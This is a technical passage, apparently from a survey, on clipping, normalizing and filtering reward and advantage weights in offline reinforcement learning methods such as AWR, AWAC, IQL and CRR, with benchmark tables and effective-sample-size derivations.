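Statisticians have studied the same operation in importance sampling. *Truncated Importance Sampling* (Ionides, 2008) analyzes an average of the form (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) min(wᵢ, c), where h is the quantity to average, w is the importance weight and c is the cap. In weighted likelihood training, h is the gradient of an example's log-likelihood.

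Clipping introduces bias because examples above the cap contribute too little. The bias is the average of h·(c − w) over all examples, counting those at or below the cap as zero. Clipping also bounds the variance, which can otherwise be infinite. Since min(w, c)² is never larger than c·w, the variance is at most c·E[h²]/n, where the expectation is over the target distribution. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) describes the two extremes for a closely related estimator, which caps the product of h and w. An infinite cap gives no bias but possibly infinite variance, and a cap of zero always gives an estimate of zero.

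With weights capped at c, a perfectly fitted model's distribution is proportional to the data distribution times min(exp(A/τ), c), where A is the advantage and τ is the temperature. Actions whose weights exceed the cap therefore keep the same proportions relative to one another as in the data. Clipping moves the model back toward the data distribution. A cap below the smallest weight makes all the weights equal, so training becomes ordinary imitation.

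The table shows this tradeoff for Gaussian advantages. At τ = σ, a cap of 20 has little effect, reducing the gain from 1σ to 0.98σ and raising the ESS from 37% to 40%. At τ = 0.5σ, it reduces the gain by more than a third, from 2σ to 1.26σ, but raises the ESS from 1.8% to 29% and cuts the gradient noise variance by a factor of about 16.

Ionides also derives how the best cap depends on the number of samples. For weights whose density falls off as w^−(α+2), the bias shrinks as c^−α. If α is below 1, the variance grows as c^(1−α)/n, and balancing the squared bias against the variance gives a cap proportional to n^(1/(1+α)). Exponentially distributed rewards produce weights of this kind, with 1/(1+α) equal to ησ, so at ησ = 0.8 the best cap grows as n^0.8. Ionides recommends √n as a general choice because it does well when α is above 1, and the estimate still converges to the right answer when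 α is smaller.

He tested this on two Gaussians with the same mean. The samples came from the narrower one, so they rarely reached the target's tails. A cap of √n had nearly the same squared error as the best possible cap. When the sampling distribution had a standard deviation of 0.75 and the target 1, a cap of n^0.25 did badly with many samples because of its bias, and a cap of n^0.75 reduced the variance too little. He also proposes choosing the cap from the data by estimating the squared bias and the variance at each possible cap and picking the cap with the smallest sum.

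The weights in his analysis have a mean of one, so the equivalent cap for reward weights is √n times the mean weight. For a batch of 256 at τ = σ, this is 16 × 1.65 ≈ 26, close to AWR's 20. At τ = 0.05σ the two caps differ greatly. The best action in the batch dominates the mean, so the √n rule cuts its weight to about a sixteenth, and the action still holds nearly all of the batch's total weight. At this temperature, AWR's fixed cap of 20 is far tighter than a good estimate of the exponential target requires.

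A constant cap also leaves a permanent bias. The capped average that Ionides studies converges to the right answer only if the cap rises with the sample size n, but more slowly than n. With the cap fixed at 20, more data brings the model closer to the capped target instead of the original one.

This bias may do little harm in AWR, because the exponential target depends on a temperature that someone chose and the advantages are noisy. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that estimating each return from a single recorded run biases the estimate of the exponentiated advantage. Suppose luck adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to an action's return. At τ = 0.05, the noise multiplies the action's expected weight before clipping by exp(0.1²/(2 × 0.05²)) = e² ≈ 7.4, although the action is no better. An uncapped exponential therefore favors actions with unpredictable results, and the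 cap limits how much any one lucky result can count.

### Clipping before or after normalization

The same cap has different effects before and after weight normalization. For the four answers from the first section at τ = 0.3, clipping the raw weights at 2 makes the top three equal and gives an ESS of 3.77. Dividing by the mean first gives weights of 2.30, 1.18, 0.43 and 0.08, so a cap of 2 changes only the best answer's weight and the ESS is 2.45. If training divides by the sum instead, no weight can exceed 1, so a cap of 20 has no effect.

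Clipping the weights before normalizing them sets an absolute limit on the advantage. In AWR, every action with an advantage above 0.15 gets a weight of 20, whatever else is in the batch. This makes clipping sensitive to errors in the baseline. If the value network underestimates every state by 0.1, all the raw weights rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 and many more actions reach the cap. Normalizing first removes the effect of this error, since a constant factor cancels when the weights are divided by their mean. But an action's weight then depends on the other actions in its batch, so the cap may lower it in one batch and not in another.

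Clipping after normalization also lowers the total weight in batches with extreme examples. In the case above, the four weights add up to 3.70 instead of 4, and the update is correspondingly smaller unless training normalizes the weights again. A second normalization restores the total but can raise the largest weight above the cap.

d3rlpy standardizes, exponentiates and clips, with no normalization afterwards. Its default optimizer is stochastic gradient descent with momentum, as in the original method, so the average weight acts as part of the learning rate. For Gaussian advantages the average capped weight is 9.2 at τ = 0.05 and 1.6 at τ = 1.0. A user who raises the temperature from one to the other and keeps the learning rate also makes the average step on the policy about 5.6 times smaller. A comparison of the two temperatures would mix both effects.

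### Why each state needs its own baseline

AWR uses a value network to compute a separate baseline for each state. For example, at a temperature of 0.1, an easy prompt might have two answers with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, and a hard prompt might have two answers with rewards of 0.2 and 0.1.

| Weights | Easy, 0.9 | Easy, 0.8 | Hard, 0.2 | Hard, 0.1 | Hard prompt's share | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
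| No baseline | 8,103 | 2,981 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 0.09% | 1.65 |
| No baseline, cap of 20 | 20 | 20 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 20% | 2.91 |
| Each prompt's mean subtracted | 1.65 | 0.61 | 1.65 | 0.61 | 50% | 3.30 |

Without a baseline, the model learns almost nothing about the hard prompt. Subtracting one overall mean from every reward would not help. Subtracting each prompt's own mean gives the two prompts equal weight and doubles the ESS. The better answer to each prompt still has 2.7 times the weight of the worse one.

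A cap without a baseline gives the hard prompt a fifth of the weight, but it also gives the two answers to the easy prompt the same weight. In a robot task, the prompts correspond to states. A running robot in mid-stride has a high expected return whatever it does next, while one about to fall has a low expected return. Weighting by the return alone therefore concentrates training on states where the robot is already running well.

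The baseline has to be accurate to within about one temperature. If the value network underestimates the hard prompt by 0.1 in this example, both of its weights rise by a factor of 2.7 and its share of the total weight grows from 50% to 73%. At AWR's temperature of 0.05, an error of 0.05 has the same effect. AWR's cap limits the damage from larger errors, since no action can get more than 20 times the weight of an average action.

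### Results on the benchmark tasks

Peng and colleagues tested AWR on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard set of simulated environments, with five random seeds per task. They compared it with their own implementation of reward-weighted regression (RWR), Peters and Schaal's 2007 method, and with several more complex algorithms, including soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a network to estimate the value of every action and uses those estimates to improve the policy. The table gives the average final return and its standard deviation across the seeds.

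| Task | RWR | AWR | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 181 ± 19 | 5,067 ± 256 | 5,909 ± 371 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,400 ± 370 | 9,136 ± 184 | 9,297 ± 1,206 |
| Hopper | 605 ± 114 | 3,405 ± 121 | 2,769 ± 552 |
| Humanoid | 509 ± 18 | 4,996 ± 697 | 8,048 ± 700 |
| LunarLander | 185 ± 23 | 229 ± 2 | not applicable |
| Walker2d | 406 ± 64 | 5,813 ± 483 | 5,805 ± 587 |

On the five walking and running tasks, AWR scored 5.6 to 28 times as high as RWR. It roughly matched SAC on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but scored much lower on Humanoid, the most complex body. It also needed more environment interaction than SAC to reach its scores.

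The gap between RWR and AWR is much larger than the variation between seeds, but it does not measure the effect of the baseline alone. RWR trains only on data from the latest policy, while AWR reuses the last 50,000 steps. The two methods also estimate returns differently.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. Peng and colleagues trained simulated characters to copy motion-capture recordings, scoring them from 0 to 1. A humanoid doing a cartwheel scored 0.03 with RWR and 0.78 with AWR, while a trotting dog scored 0.86 with both. Peng and colleagues suggest that RWR found the humanoid's acrobatic movements harder to learn than the dog's ordinary locomotion.

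In separate ablations, Peng and colleagues removed AWR's baseline, removed its replay buffer so that it trained only on the latest policy's data, and replaced TD(λ) with plain observed returns. Removing the baseline or the replay buffer did the most harm, while the version with plain returns remained competitive on some tasks. They show these results only as learning curves, so the size of the baseline's contribution is hard to state precisely. The October 2019 version of the paper reports no ablation of the cap or the temperature.

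The ablation without a baseline may have removed the reward weighting as well. If it kept τ = 0.05 and the cap of 20, and the returns were in their original units, then every return above 0.15 reached the cap. On a task where nearly all returns are higher than that, nearly every action would get the same weight, and the method would imitate its replay buffer.

The harm from removing replay fits the ESS calculations. Each iteration draws 256,000 examples (1,000 batches of 256), or about 5 per step in a buffer of 50,000 steps. If the version without replay also takes 1,000 gradient steps, it draws each of its 2,000 steps about 128 times, and at an ESS fraction of 47% its effective sample size is below 1,000. Peng and colleagues attribute the instability without replay to possible overfitting. They varied the buffer size from 5,000 to 500,000 steps. Small buffers made training unstable, and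 large ones made it steadier but slower, because the old data kept the policy close to its past behavior.

AWR can also train on a fixed dataset by treating the data as the buffer. On datasets of a million steps recorded from SAC-trained policies, it matched or outperformed those policies. Peng and colleagues also present this result only as plots.

### When each state appears only once

Reward weights affect which actions a policy prefers only if the model has to trade one action off against another. Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues (2021), in *Q-Value Weighted Regression*, point out that a robot in a continuous state space almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the buffer usually holds one action per state. The policy can then maximize w·log π(a | s) by giving that action all the probability, for any positive weight w. They prove that in this situation AWR's policy update converges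 to a copy of the buffer, including its bad actions, for discrete and Gaussian policies. The same reasoning applies to language model data with a single answer per prompt.

In practice, training does not reach that point, so the weights still determine which examples the network fits first and how it compromises between similar states. At τ = 0.05, an action with an advantage of −0.5 has a weight of about 0.00005, roughly 440,000 times smaller than a capped weight, so the network would hardly begin to fit it in 1,000 steps. Higher temperatures give less protection, because poor actions keep enough weight for a large network to memorize them eventually.

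Kozakowski and colleagues built a simple game, BitFlip, to show the failure. The player has N bits and five moves, and each move flips one bit, earning +1 for turning a 0 into a 1 and −1 for the reverse. They trained AWR on 10,000 interactions in total. Its score began to fall at N = 8, where the game has 1,280 states. With 20 to 30 bits, there were too many states for them to repeat, and AWR struggled to flip even one bit correctly.

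Their alternative, Q-value weighted regression, trains a network to predict the return of any action in a given state. The method then samples several actions for each stored state and weights each by its exponentiated advantage. The policy is therefore trained on both good and bad actions in the same state, with more weight on the better ones. Q-value weighted regression kept a high score in their game up to 30 bits, or about five billion states. Because they designed the game to expose this weakness in AWR, it shows that AWR can fail this way but not how often it does on ordinary tasks.

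## AWAC and implicit Q-learning: normalizing over the batch and tuning temperature by task

AWR estimates advantages from the returns recorded in its buffer. Two later methods keep its weighted loss but take the advantages from a critic, a network Q(s, a) that predicts the return after taking action a in state s. Advantage weighted actor-critic (AWAC), published in 2020, trains the critic to evaluate the current policy. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), published in 2021, never evaluates the critic on actions outside the dataset. Both omit the per-state normalizer Z(s) and use different temperatures for different tasks.

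### Why AWAC drops the normalizer for each state

In *AWAC*, Nair, Gupta and colleagues wanted a robot to learn from a fixed dataset and then keep improving on data it collected itself. In their hardest simulated tasks, a five-fingered hand had to spin a pen, open a door or move a ball to a target. Each task came with 25 human demonstrations and 500 attempts by a policy trained to imitate them. The reward was −1 at every step until the hand succeeded and 0 afterwards.

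In theory, the loss divides each weight by Z(s), the average of exp(A/τ) over the dataset's actions in state s. Nair and colleagues tested this version, estimating Z(s) from ten sampled actions per state. The table gives the success rates after online training.

| Task | With Z(s) | Without Z(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Pen | 84% | 98% |
| Door | 0% | 95% |
| Ball | 0% | 54% |

They offer two explanations. The first is that the normalizer changes only how much each state counts, and preserving the states' proportions has little value because the states in the data already differ from those the trained policy will visit. The second is that errors in the estimate of Z(s) add variance to training.

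Ten samples give a poor estimate of Z(s). If the advantages are Gaussian, the average of ten exponential weights has a typical error of about 40% at a sharpness of ησ = 1 and more than 200% at ησ = 2. The formula also averages over actions from the policy in training, whereas the derivation requires actions from the data. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this estimate, but it does not show that the exact normalizer would hurt performance.

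Omitting Z(s) gives more weight to states where the choice of action matters. With Gaussian advantages, a state with ησ = 2 gets 7.4 times the weight of a state where all actions are equally good. This may even help on tasks such as the door, where success depends on a few moments.

Nair and colleagues set τ = 0.3 for the manipulation tasks and 1.0 for the standard locomotion tasks. If the hand is 50 steps from success and one action would bring success a step sooner, that action raises the return by about 0.6 with their discount factor of 0.99. It therefore gets 7.5 times the weight of the slower action at τ = 0.3, but would get only 1.8 times the weight at τ = 1.0. They considered adjusting the temperature automatically to enforce a divergence limit, but this would require the probabilities the data-collecting policy gave its actions.

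### Self-normalized weights over a batch

Nair and colleagues' published equations have no normalizer over the batch either. In *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) write AWAC's loss with a single divisor, the average of exp(A/τ) over the whole dataset. A constant divisor only rescales the loss. A program would have to estimate this average, most simply with the mean weight of the current batch. Dividing by the batch mean is the same as taking a softmax of A/τ over the batch and multiplying by the batch size.

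Weights divided by their own batch's sum or mean are called self-normalized. They introduce a small bias, because the same examples appear in both the numerator and the denominator. If w is a weight scaled to have a mean of one over the dataset, g is the quantity to average and μ is its true weighted mean, the bias in a batch of n is approximately

−(1/n) E[w²(g − μ)].

For Gaussian rewards at ησ = 1, the formula implies that a batch of 256 underestimates the weighted mean reward by about 0.01σ on average. This bias hardly matters, because the random error of the estimate is about 0.15σ. Using a fixed divisor removes the bias but raises the random error to 0.22σ. Self-normalization is more accurate here because a batch with unusually large weights has both a large numerator and a large denominator, so the two errors partly cancel. The bias increases with sharpness, by a factor of about 40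 from ησ = 1 to ησ = 2, and is much larger for very small batches of language model answers.

In training, g is the gradient. Once the policy fits its weighted target well, the average gradient is near zero, so self-normalization barely changes the noise. Its main benefit is then to keep the total weight per batch constant, which prevents overly large updates.

A drawback of normalizing over the batch is that an example's weight depends on the rest of its batch. For example, at τ = 0.3, an action with an advantage of 0.3 gets 48% of the weight in a batch of four if the other three advantages are 0. If one of the others is 0.9 instead, the first action's share falls to 11%, below the equal share of 25%, even though the action is still better than average.

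Large batches reduce this dependence. AWAC used batches of 1,024. If advantages are Gaussian, the mean weight in a batch of that size varies by about 4% at ησ = 1 and 23% at ησ = 2, so the divisor is nearly constant when ησ is small. The d3rlpy library gives AWAC the same cap and default temperature as its later version of AWR, so d3rlpy's results can differ from those of the published equations even at the same temperature.

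### Implicit Q-learning and its three temperatures

Kostrikov and colleagues changed how the critic learns. An ordinary critic estimates the value of the next state from the best next action, which may not appear in the data. IQL instead fits a value network V(s) to the critic's values for recorded actions, using an asymmetric squared error. At an expectile level of 0.9, errors where the recorded action is worth more than V(s) count nine times as much as errors in the other direction, so V(s) settles near the value of the better actions in the data. A level of 0.5 gives the ordinary mean, and levels approaching 1 give the value of the best recorded action.

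The critic then learns from the reward plus the discounted V of the next state, without using the policy. The policy is extracted separately with the weighted loss, using exp(η(Q − V)) as the weight, so a user can try several temperatures without retraining the critic.

Kostrikov and colleagues evaluated IQL on D4RL, a standard collection of offline reinforcement learning datasets. They capped the weights at 100 on all tasks, so the cap takes effect when the advantage reaches ln(100)/η.

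| Tasks | Expectile level | Inverse temperature η | Temperature τ | Advantage at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (running and hopping) | 0.7 | 3 | 0.33 | 1.54 |
| Ant Maze (a four-legged robot in a maze) | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Kitchen and Adroit (manipulation) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2 | 9.21 |

The temperatures differ by a factor of 20. Kostrikov and colleagues list them without deriving them, but the tasks differ in ways that would require different values.

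"Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning" subtracts 1 from every reward in Ant Maze, so the robot loses 1 per step until it reaches the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, saving one step raises the discounted return by 0.37 when the goal is 100 steps away, but by only 0.05 when it is 300 steps away. At 100 steps, the action that saves a step gets 3 times the weight of the slower one with η = 3 and 39 times the weight with η = 10. At 300 steps, even η = 10 gives a ratio of only 1.6. Because discounting makes most advantages small in a long maze, η must be large for the weights to favor better actions noticeably.

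Gentle weights suit the manipulation datasets for different reasons. Kostrikov and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, because these datasets are small. Sharp weights would make them effectively smaller. There was also less to gain from weighting. On the Kitchen tasks, IQL scored 160 in total and plain imitation 155, whereas on Ant Maze the totals were 378 and 100.

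The locomotion setting, η = 3, is hard to interpret because of how the rewards were scaled. According to the paper, the rewards were divided by the difference in return between the best and worst trajectories in each dataset. The returns of those two trajectories then differ by 1 over a whole episode, so a single action's advantage would rarely come close to 0.1, and even an advantage of 0.1 gives a weight of only 1.35. Training would then be almost the same as plain imitation. Yet IQL scored 692 in total on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 467 for imitation, which suggests that the implementation used a larger reward scale.

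*Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) measured how much IQL depends on such details. Removing reward normalization lowered its total score by 17.2%, the largest drop among five harmful changes to the implementation. Raising the expectile level too far lowered it by 16.2%. Removing the normalization changes both the scale on which the critic learns and the sharpness of the weights, so the temperature may account for only part of the drop.

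The expectile level also affects the weights, because V(s) is the baseline. For Gaussian action values with standard deviation σ, V(s) lies 0.34σ above the mean at a level of 0.7 and 0.86σ above it at 0.9. At 0.9, only 19% of recorded actions have a positive advantage, compared with half under AWR's baseline. The higher baseline also partly compensates for the missing Z(s) by keeping the average weight in a state closer to 1. At 0.9, that average is 0.70 when ησ = 1 and 1.32 when ησ = 2, compared with 1.65 and 7.4 if the mean were the baseline.

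### How sensitive training is to the weights

The appendix to *LAPO* reports the same difficulty in using advantage weights to train a generative model of actions. A high temperature kept the policy too close to the data, so it performed poorly, while a low one produced very large weights that disrupted training. The temperature therefore had to be tuned for each task. To avoid this, LAPO replaced the exponential weights with two fixed ones, 0.9 for actions with a positive advantage and 0.1 for the rest.

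A sweep of the larger weight shows how much poor actions should count. The smaller weight is one minus the larger, so a setting of 0.5 weights all actions equally. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert, although maze scores can exceed 100. The last row averages all 12 tasks in the sweep.

| Task | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, running forward | 43 | 71 | 74 | 61 |
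| Maze2d, large maze | 133 | 182 | 201 | 147 |
| Kitchen, complete demonstrations | 52 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| Average of 12 tasks | 64 | 86 | 91 | 85 |

Moving from equal weights to a ratio of about 2 to 1 gave most of the improvement. Going from 9 to 1 up to 99 to 1 lowered the average, mainly because of the large maze, but this decline is uncertain because each setting had three seeds and the intervals are wide (147 ± 44 for the large maze at 0.99). The sweep also does not measure how IQL or AWAC would respond to a change in temperature, because a few actions can dominate under exponential weights, and two-level weights are much less prone to this. If half of the actions have a positive advantage, the ESS fraction with two-level weights is 61% at the 0.9 setting and never falls below 50%.

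### Why poor actions still pull on the policy

Sharp weights may be necessary when good actions are rare. If 1% of the actions in a state are good and the rest have weights near 1, the good actions need weights of about 100 to get half the probability in the weighted target. IQL caps weights at 100, so if only 0.1% of the actions are good, they get at most about 9%.

Hu (2025), in *CAWR*, calls the resulting problem over-conservatism and identifies a second cause in the loss. Most robot policies are Gaussian, meaning the network outputs a preferred action and a spread around it. If the spread is fixed, maximizing the weighted log-likelihood is the same as minimizing a weighted squared distance to the recorded actions, so the best preferred action is their weighted average. Hu proves a bound on how far poor actions can move this average. The bound grows with the share of poor actions, their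 weights and their distance from the good ones.

For example, suppose 90% of the actions in the data are poor ones at −1 and 10% are good ones at +1, whose advantage is 1 higher. At η = 3, a good action has 20 times the weight of a poor one, but the policy's most likely action is only 0.38. That action isn't in the data, and it may be worse than either of the two that are. At η = 10, the most likely action is 0.999 without a cap, or 0.94 with IQL's cap of 100 on the weights and an average advantage of zero.

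Hu replaces the squared distance with losses that grow more slowly for distant actions, and also samples poor actions less often. One of these losses is the absolute distance, for which the preferred action that minimizes the weighted loss is the weighted median. In the example at η = 3, the median is +1, because the good actions hold 69% of the weight. Hu reports better results than IQL on several D4RL datasets.

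Cetin and colleagues found that network size explains much of the same failure. They merged data from agents trained on different tasks and recomputed the rewards for one target task. AWAC could teach a simulated humanoid to stand from the running, walking or standing data alone, but it scored near zero when trained on all three. Across four environments, its average score fell from 89 on data collected for the target task to 69 on mixed data. With a larger policy network and five critics, the score on mixed data rose to 92.

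They also plotted the weighted target that AWAC was trained to fit and found the policy's preferred action far from the target's mean on mixed data. Performance collapsed with more flexible policy distributions, although these would seem the natural remedy. The improvement from larger networks also runs against Kozakowski and colleagues' argument that a flexible enough policy copies every recorded action. Networks of the sizes tested apparently underfit the good actions more than they memorized the poor ones. It is therefore worth trying a larger policy network before lowering the temperature on varied data.

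### The objection that weights cannot leave the data

An action that never occurs in the data has zero probability in the weighted target, no matter how sharp the weights are, so even the greedy limit gives only the best recorded action for each state. A Gaussian policy may choose an action between recorded ones, as in the example above, but the weights do not move it toward a better action there.

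The policy can instead follow the critic's gradient. It proposes an action, the gradient shows which change to that action would raise Q, and training moves the policy that way. Suppose the recorded throttle settings for a vehicle run from 0.2 to 0.6 and Q rises until 0.9. Weighted regression can reach 0.6, while following the gradient moves the policy on toward 0.9. In offline training, an added imitation term usually limits how far the policy moves. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) presents this as an alternative to weighted regression for extracting a policy from IQL's critic.

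Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) studied critic training and policy extraction separately in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* The extraction method often mattered more than how the critic was trained. Replacing weighted regression with the critic's gradient plus an imitation term often improved performance substantially, because weighted regression did not make full use of what the critic had learned.

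The standard reply is that staying with recorded actions protects the policy from the critic's errors. The critic has no data at a throttle of 0.9, so its high estimate there may be wrong, and a policy that follows the gradient moves toward such errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says IQL's main lesson is that a policy can improve on the data without maximizing over unsupported actions. Nair and colleagues saw the danger with soft actor-critic, which follows its critic without an imitation term. On HalfCheetah, it did about as well without the prior data as with it, and its performance dropped at the start of online training even when they first trained its policy by imitation.

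Which kind of method scores higher depends largely on how well the data cover the possible actions. In the experiments by Cetin and colleagues, TD3, another method that follows its critic without an imitation term, averaged 46 on data from the target task and 60 on the more varied mixed data. AWAC scored higher on both, but its score fell as the data became more varied. With larger networks, IQL scored 77 on the Ant Maze datasets, AWAC scored 71, and TD3 with an imitation term scored 56, while all three scored about 90 on locomotion. These methods also train their critics differently, so the Ant Maze gap does not isolate the effect of the extraction method.

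Cetin and colleagues also propose a compromise that leaves training unchanged. When the policy acts, it samples several actions and takes the one with the highest Q-value. This makes action selection greedier without another round of weighting, but it relies on the critic's estimates when sampled actions fall outside the data.

New data can also remove the restriction, since weighted regression can learn any action once the policy has tried it. Nair and colleagues first trained AWAC on D4RL data from random policies and then let it collect 500,000 steps of its own. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, its score rose from 2 to 53 on HalfCheetah and from 10 to 63 on Hopper, but only from 5 to 12 on Walker2D.

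## Critic-regularized regression and best-of-n training: filtering instead of weighting

Filtered imitation gives a reward weight of 1 to examples that pass a test and 0 to the rest, so the weights need no cap. But the filter ignores how far an example is from the threshold, so an excellent action gets the same weight as one that barely passed, and a near miss gets none.

### One algorithm, two kinds of weight

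Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Critic Regularized Regression*, compared filters and exponential weights inside a single offline algorithm. Critic-regularized regression (CRR) trains a critic on a fixed dataset and then maximizes the average of f·log π(a | s) over the recorded actions, where f depends on the action's advantage A. They tried three versions:

- Exponential weights use f = exp(A/τ) with τ = 1 and a cap of 20. This has the same form as AWAC, which appeared at about the same time.
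- The filter uses f = 1 if A is above zero and f = 0 otherwise.
- The strict filter uses the same rule with a higher baseline.

CRR's ordinary baseline is the average of the critic's values for four actions sampled from the policy being trained. The strict filter uses the highest of the four values instead, so a recorded action passes only if its value is higher than all four.

With an exact critic and finitely many states and actions, the filter cannot make the policy worse. Every action that passes is worth at least the old policy's average in that state, so a policy that chooses only among passing actions cannot have a lower average. Wang, Novikov and colleagues prove this and a matching result for exponential weights under a KL limit.

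They tested CRR on 16 simulated control and locomotion tasks. The table shows eight of them, with average scores over three random seeds.

| Task | Imitation | Exponential weights | Filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 386 | 664 | 860 | 858 |
| Walker, standing | 386 | 797 | 881 | 929 |
| Fish, swimming | 466 | 517 | 585 | 596 |
| Cheetah, running | 407 | 577 | 453 | 415 |
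| Humanoid, running | 382 | 586 | 412 | 226 |
| Humanoid, corridor | 220 | 918 | 484 | 245 |
| Rodent, jumping gaps | 463 | 957 | 492 | 392 |
| Rodent, timed tapping | 325 | 543 | 615 | 588 |

The filter scored higher than exponential weights on 9 of the 16 tasks, but mostly by small margins. Exponential weights won by large margins on the humanoid tasks and the rodent gaps task, and averaged 628 over all 16 tasks, compared with 552 for the filter. On four other tasks with a simulated robot arm, the two did about equally well. Each score comes from the best saved checkpoint of each run, which raises all the scores and probably helps unstable versions most.

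Wang, Novikov and colleagues suggest that the easy tasks need little data, so the filter gains by removing poor actions more thoroughly. Exponential weights at τ = 1 still give an action with an advantage of −0.5 about 61% of the weight of an average one. On the hard tasks, the filter may leave too little to learn from. When the humanoid was learning to run, the filter kept 10% to 12% of the actions, or about 110 from a batch of 1,024, and the strict filter kept 2% to 5%, or 20 to 50. The strict filter did worse than plain imitation on this task. This explanation is a conjecture, but the scores follow the order it predicts. Wang, Novikov and colleagues also tried other temperatures, from 0.1 upward, on a few tasks and saw little effect.

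A fixed threshold is also vulnerable to drift in the critic. As the policy improves, a smaller share of the recorded actions should pass, but Critic Regularized Regression reports that the share rose. It attributes the rise to the critic overestimating the recorded actions, which lets poor ones through. The strict baseline offsets this error, which helps on some tasks.

### Filtering on luck

The quality of the advantage estimate can matter more than the shape of the weights. Wang, Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two levers. Lever 1 pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and lever 2 always pays 0.9. Lever 1 accounts for two thirds of the recorded pulls. The average payoff in the data is 0.63, so the half of lever 1 pulls that pay 1 look much better than average, and all lever 2 pulls look somewhat better.

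When the weights use the observed payoff, the exponential target favors lever 1 at every temperature, with a minimum probability of 58% near τ = 0.46. A filter on the same payoffs keeps one third of the data from each lever, so the trained policy picks each lever half of the time. A good critic estimates lever 1's average payoff at only 0.5, so a filter on its advantages keeps only lever 2. Filtering on payoffs therefore reduces the bias from lucky outcomes, and filtering with a critic that averages over outcomes removes it.

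### Recent comparisons in robotics

Researchers still use both kinds of weight. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) includes both as baselines for flow policies, which generate an action by gradually transforming random noise. These policies have no exact likelihood, so the weight multiplies their training error instead. One baseline trains only on actions with positive advantages, and the other uses exponential weights capped at 100.

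Several 2026 papers compare filtering and weighting directly, with mixed results. *Learning Multimodal One-step Flow Policy via Value-weighted Optimal Transport* (2026) weights each recorded action by a softmax between its value and the value of the current policy's action. This weight acts as a soft filter, rising smoothly from 0 to 1 as the advantage grows. Replacing it with exponential weights raised the score from 94.0 to 97.6 on a large maze for a four-legged robot and from 82.4 to 88.6 on a medium maze for a humanoid. However, exponential weights lowered the score from 48.3 to 34.2 on a large humanoid maze and from 46.8 to 36.8 on a ball game.

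*AWLS* reports that on four tasks with a robot hand, imitation succeeded 55.2% of the time and training with graded advantage weights 62.2%. Keeping only the better half of the demonstrations helped, but less than weighting all of them. A control shuffled the advantages among the examples, which leaves the set of weights and therefore the ESS unchanged. Performance stayed at the level of imitation, so the improvement came from giving large weights to the right actions.

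*STEAM* (2026) describes the opposite problem, weights that are too flat. Exponential weights raised a real robot's success rate at folding towels from 33.3% to 73.3%, but a policy trained with a binary good-or-bad label as an extra input did better still. The paper attributes the gap to the flat weights, which let the many frames in which the robot stalled or went backward still influence the policy. The temperature τ partly determines how flat the weights are. The method's advantage estimates always lie between −1 and 1, so the best frame gets at most e² ≈ 7 times the weight of the worst at τ = 1, but up to 55 times at τ = 0.5.

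*Support-Preserving Action Rectification* (*SPAR*, 2026) chooses separately whether to give actions with negative advantages zero weight and whether to make the remaining weights equal or exponential. It filters out negative-advantage actions when rewards are frequent and keeps all actions when rewards are sparse. With sparse rewards, a policy may have to pass through unremarkable steps to reach the goal, and a filter can remove those steps.

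If rejected examples stay in the batch with zero weight, a filter that keeps 11% of the data leaves only about 28 examples in a batch of 256 that affect the update. *WARP-RM* (2026) removes the rejected examples before training starts, so every batch is full. This restores the ESS of each update, but the dataset is still only 11% of its original size.

### Reward gained for a given ESS or KL divergence

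A filter that keeps the top share p of the examples has an ESS fraction of p and a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the original data. If rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the filter raises the mean reward by exactly σφ(z)/p, where z is the threshold in standard deviations above the mean and φ is the standard Gaussian density. The table compares the filter with exponential weighting at the same ESS, using the earlier formulas. The last column shows hinge-shaped weights, which are zero up to a threshold c and proportional to r − c above it.

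| ESS fraction | Exponential weights | Filter | Hinge-shaped weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 0.50σ for 0.13 nats | 0.38σ for 0.25 nats | 0.53σ for 0.17 nats |
| 37% | 1.00σ for 0.50 nats | 1.02σ for 1.00 nat | 1.16σ for 0.84 nats |
| 10.5% | 1.50σ for 1.13 nats | 1.73σ for 2.25 nats | 1.84σ for 2.05 nats |
| 1.8% | 2.00σ for 2.00 nats | 2.45σ for 4.00 nats | 2.55σ for 3.78 nats |

When a few examples carry most of the weight, a filter raises the mean reward more than exponential weights do at the same ESS. At an ESS of 1.8%, the filter gains 2.45σ and exponential weights gain 2σ. Above an ESS fraction of about 42%, exponential weights gain more, because the filter then keeps many examples and weights them equally.

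At the same KL divergence, exponential weights always gain more reward than a filter. With Gaussian rewards and a KL divergence of 2 nats, exponential weights raise the mean reward by 2σ, while a filter keeps the top 13.5% of samples and raises it by 1.61σ. A filter always has the highest KL divergence possible for its effective sample size (ESS) fraction, and exponential weights on Gaussian rewards have exactly half the maximum for theirs.

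The hinge shape follows from maximizing the mean reward under an ESS limit. Scale the weights so that their mean is one. The weighted mean reward is then E[wr] and the ESS fraction is 1/E[w²], so the task is to maximize E[wr] with E[w] = 1, a limit on E[w²] and no negative weights. Using a multiplier c for the mean and λ for the squares, the problem separates into one small problem per example:

maximize wr − cw − λw²/2 over w ≥ 0.

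Setting the derivative to zero gives w = (r − c)/λ. If r is below c, this is negative, so the best allowed weight is zero. The best weights are therefore proportional to max(0, r − c), and a tighter ESS limit lowers the threshold c.

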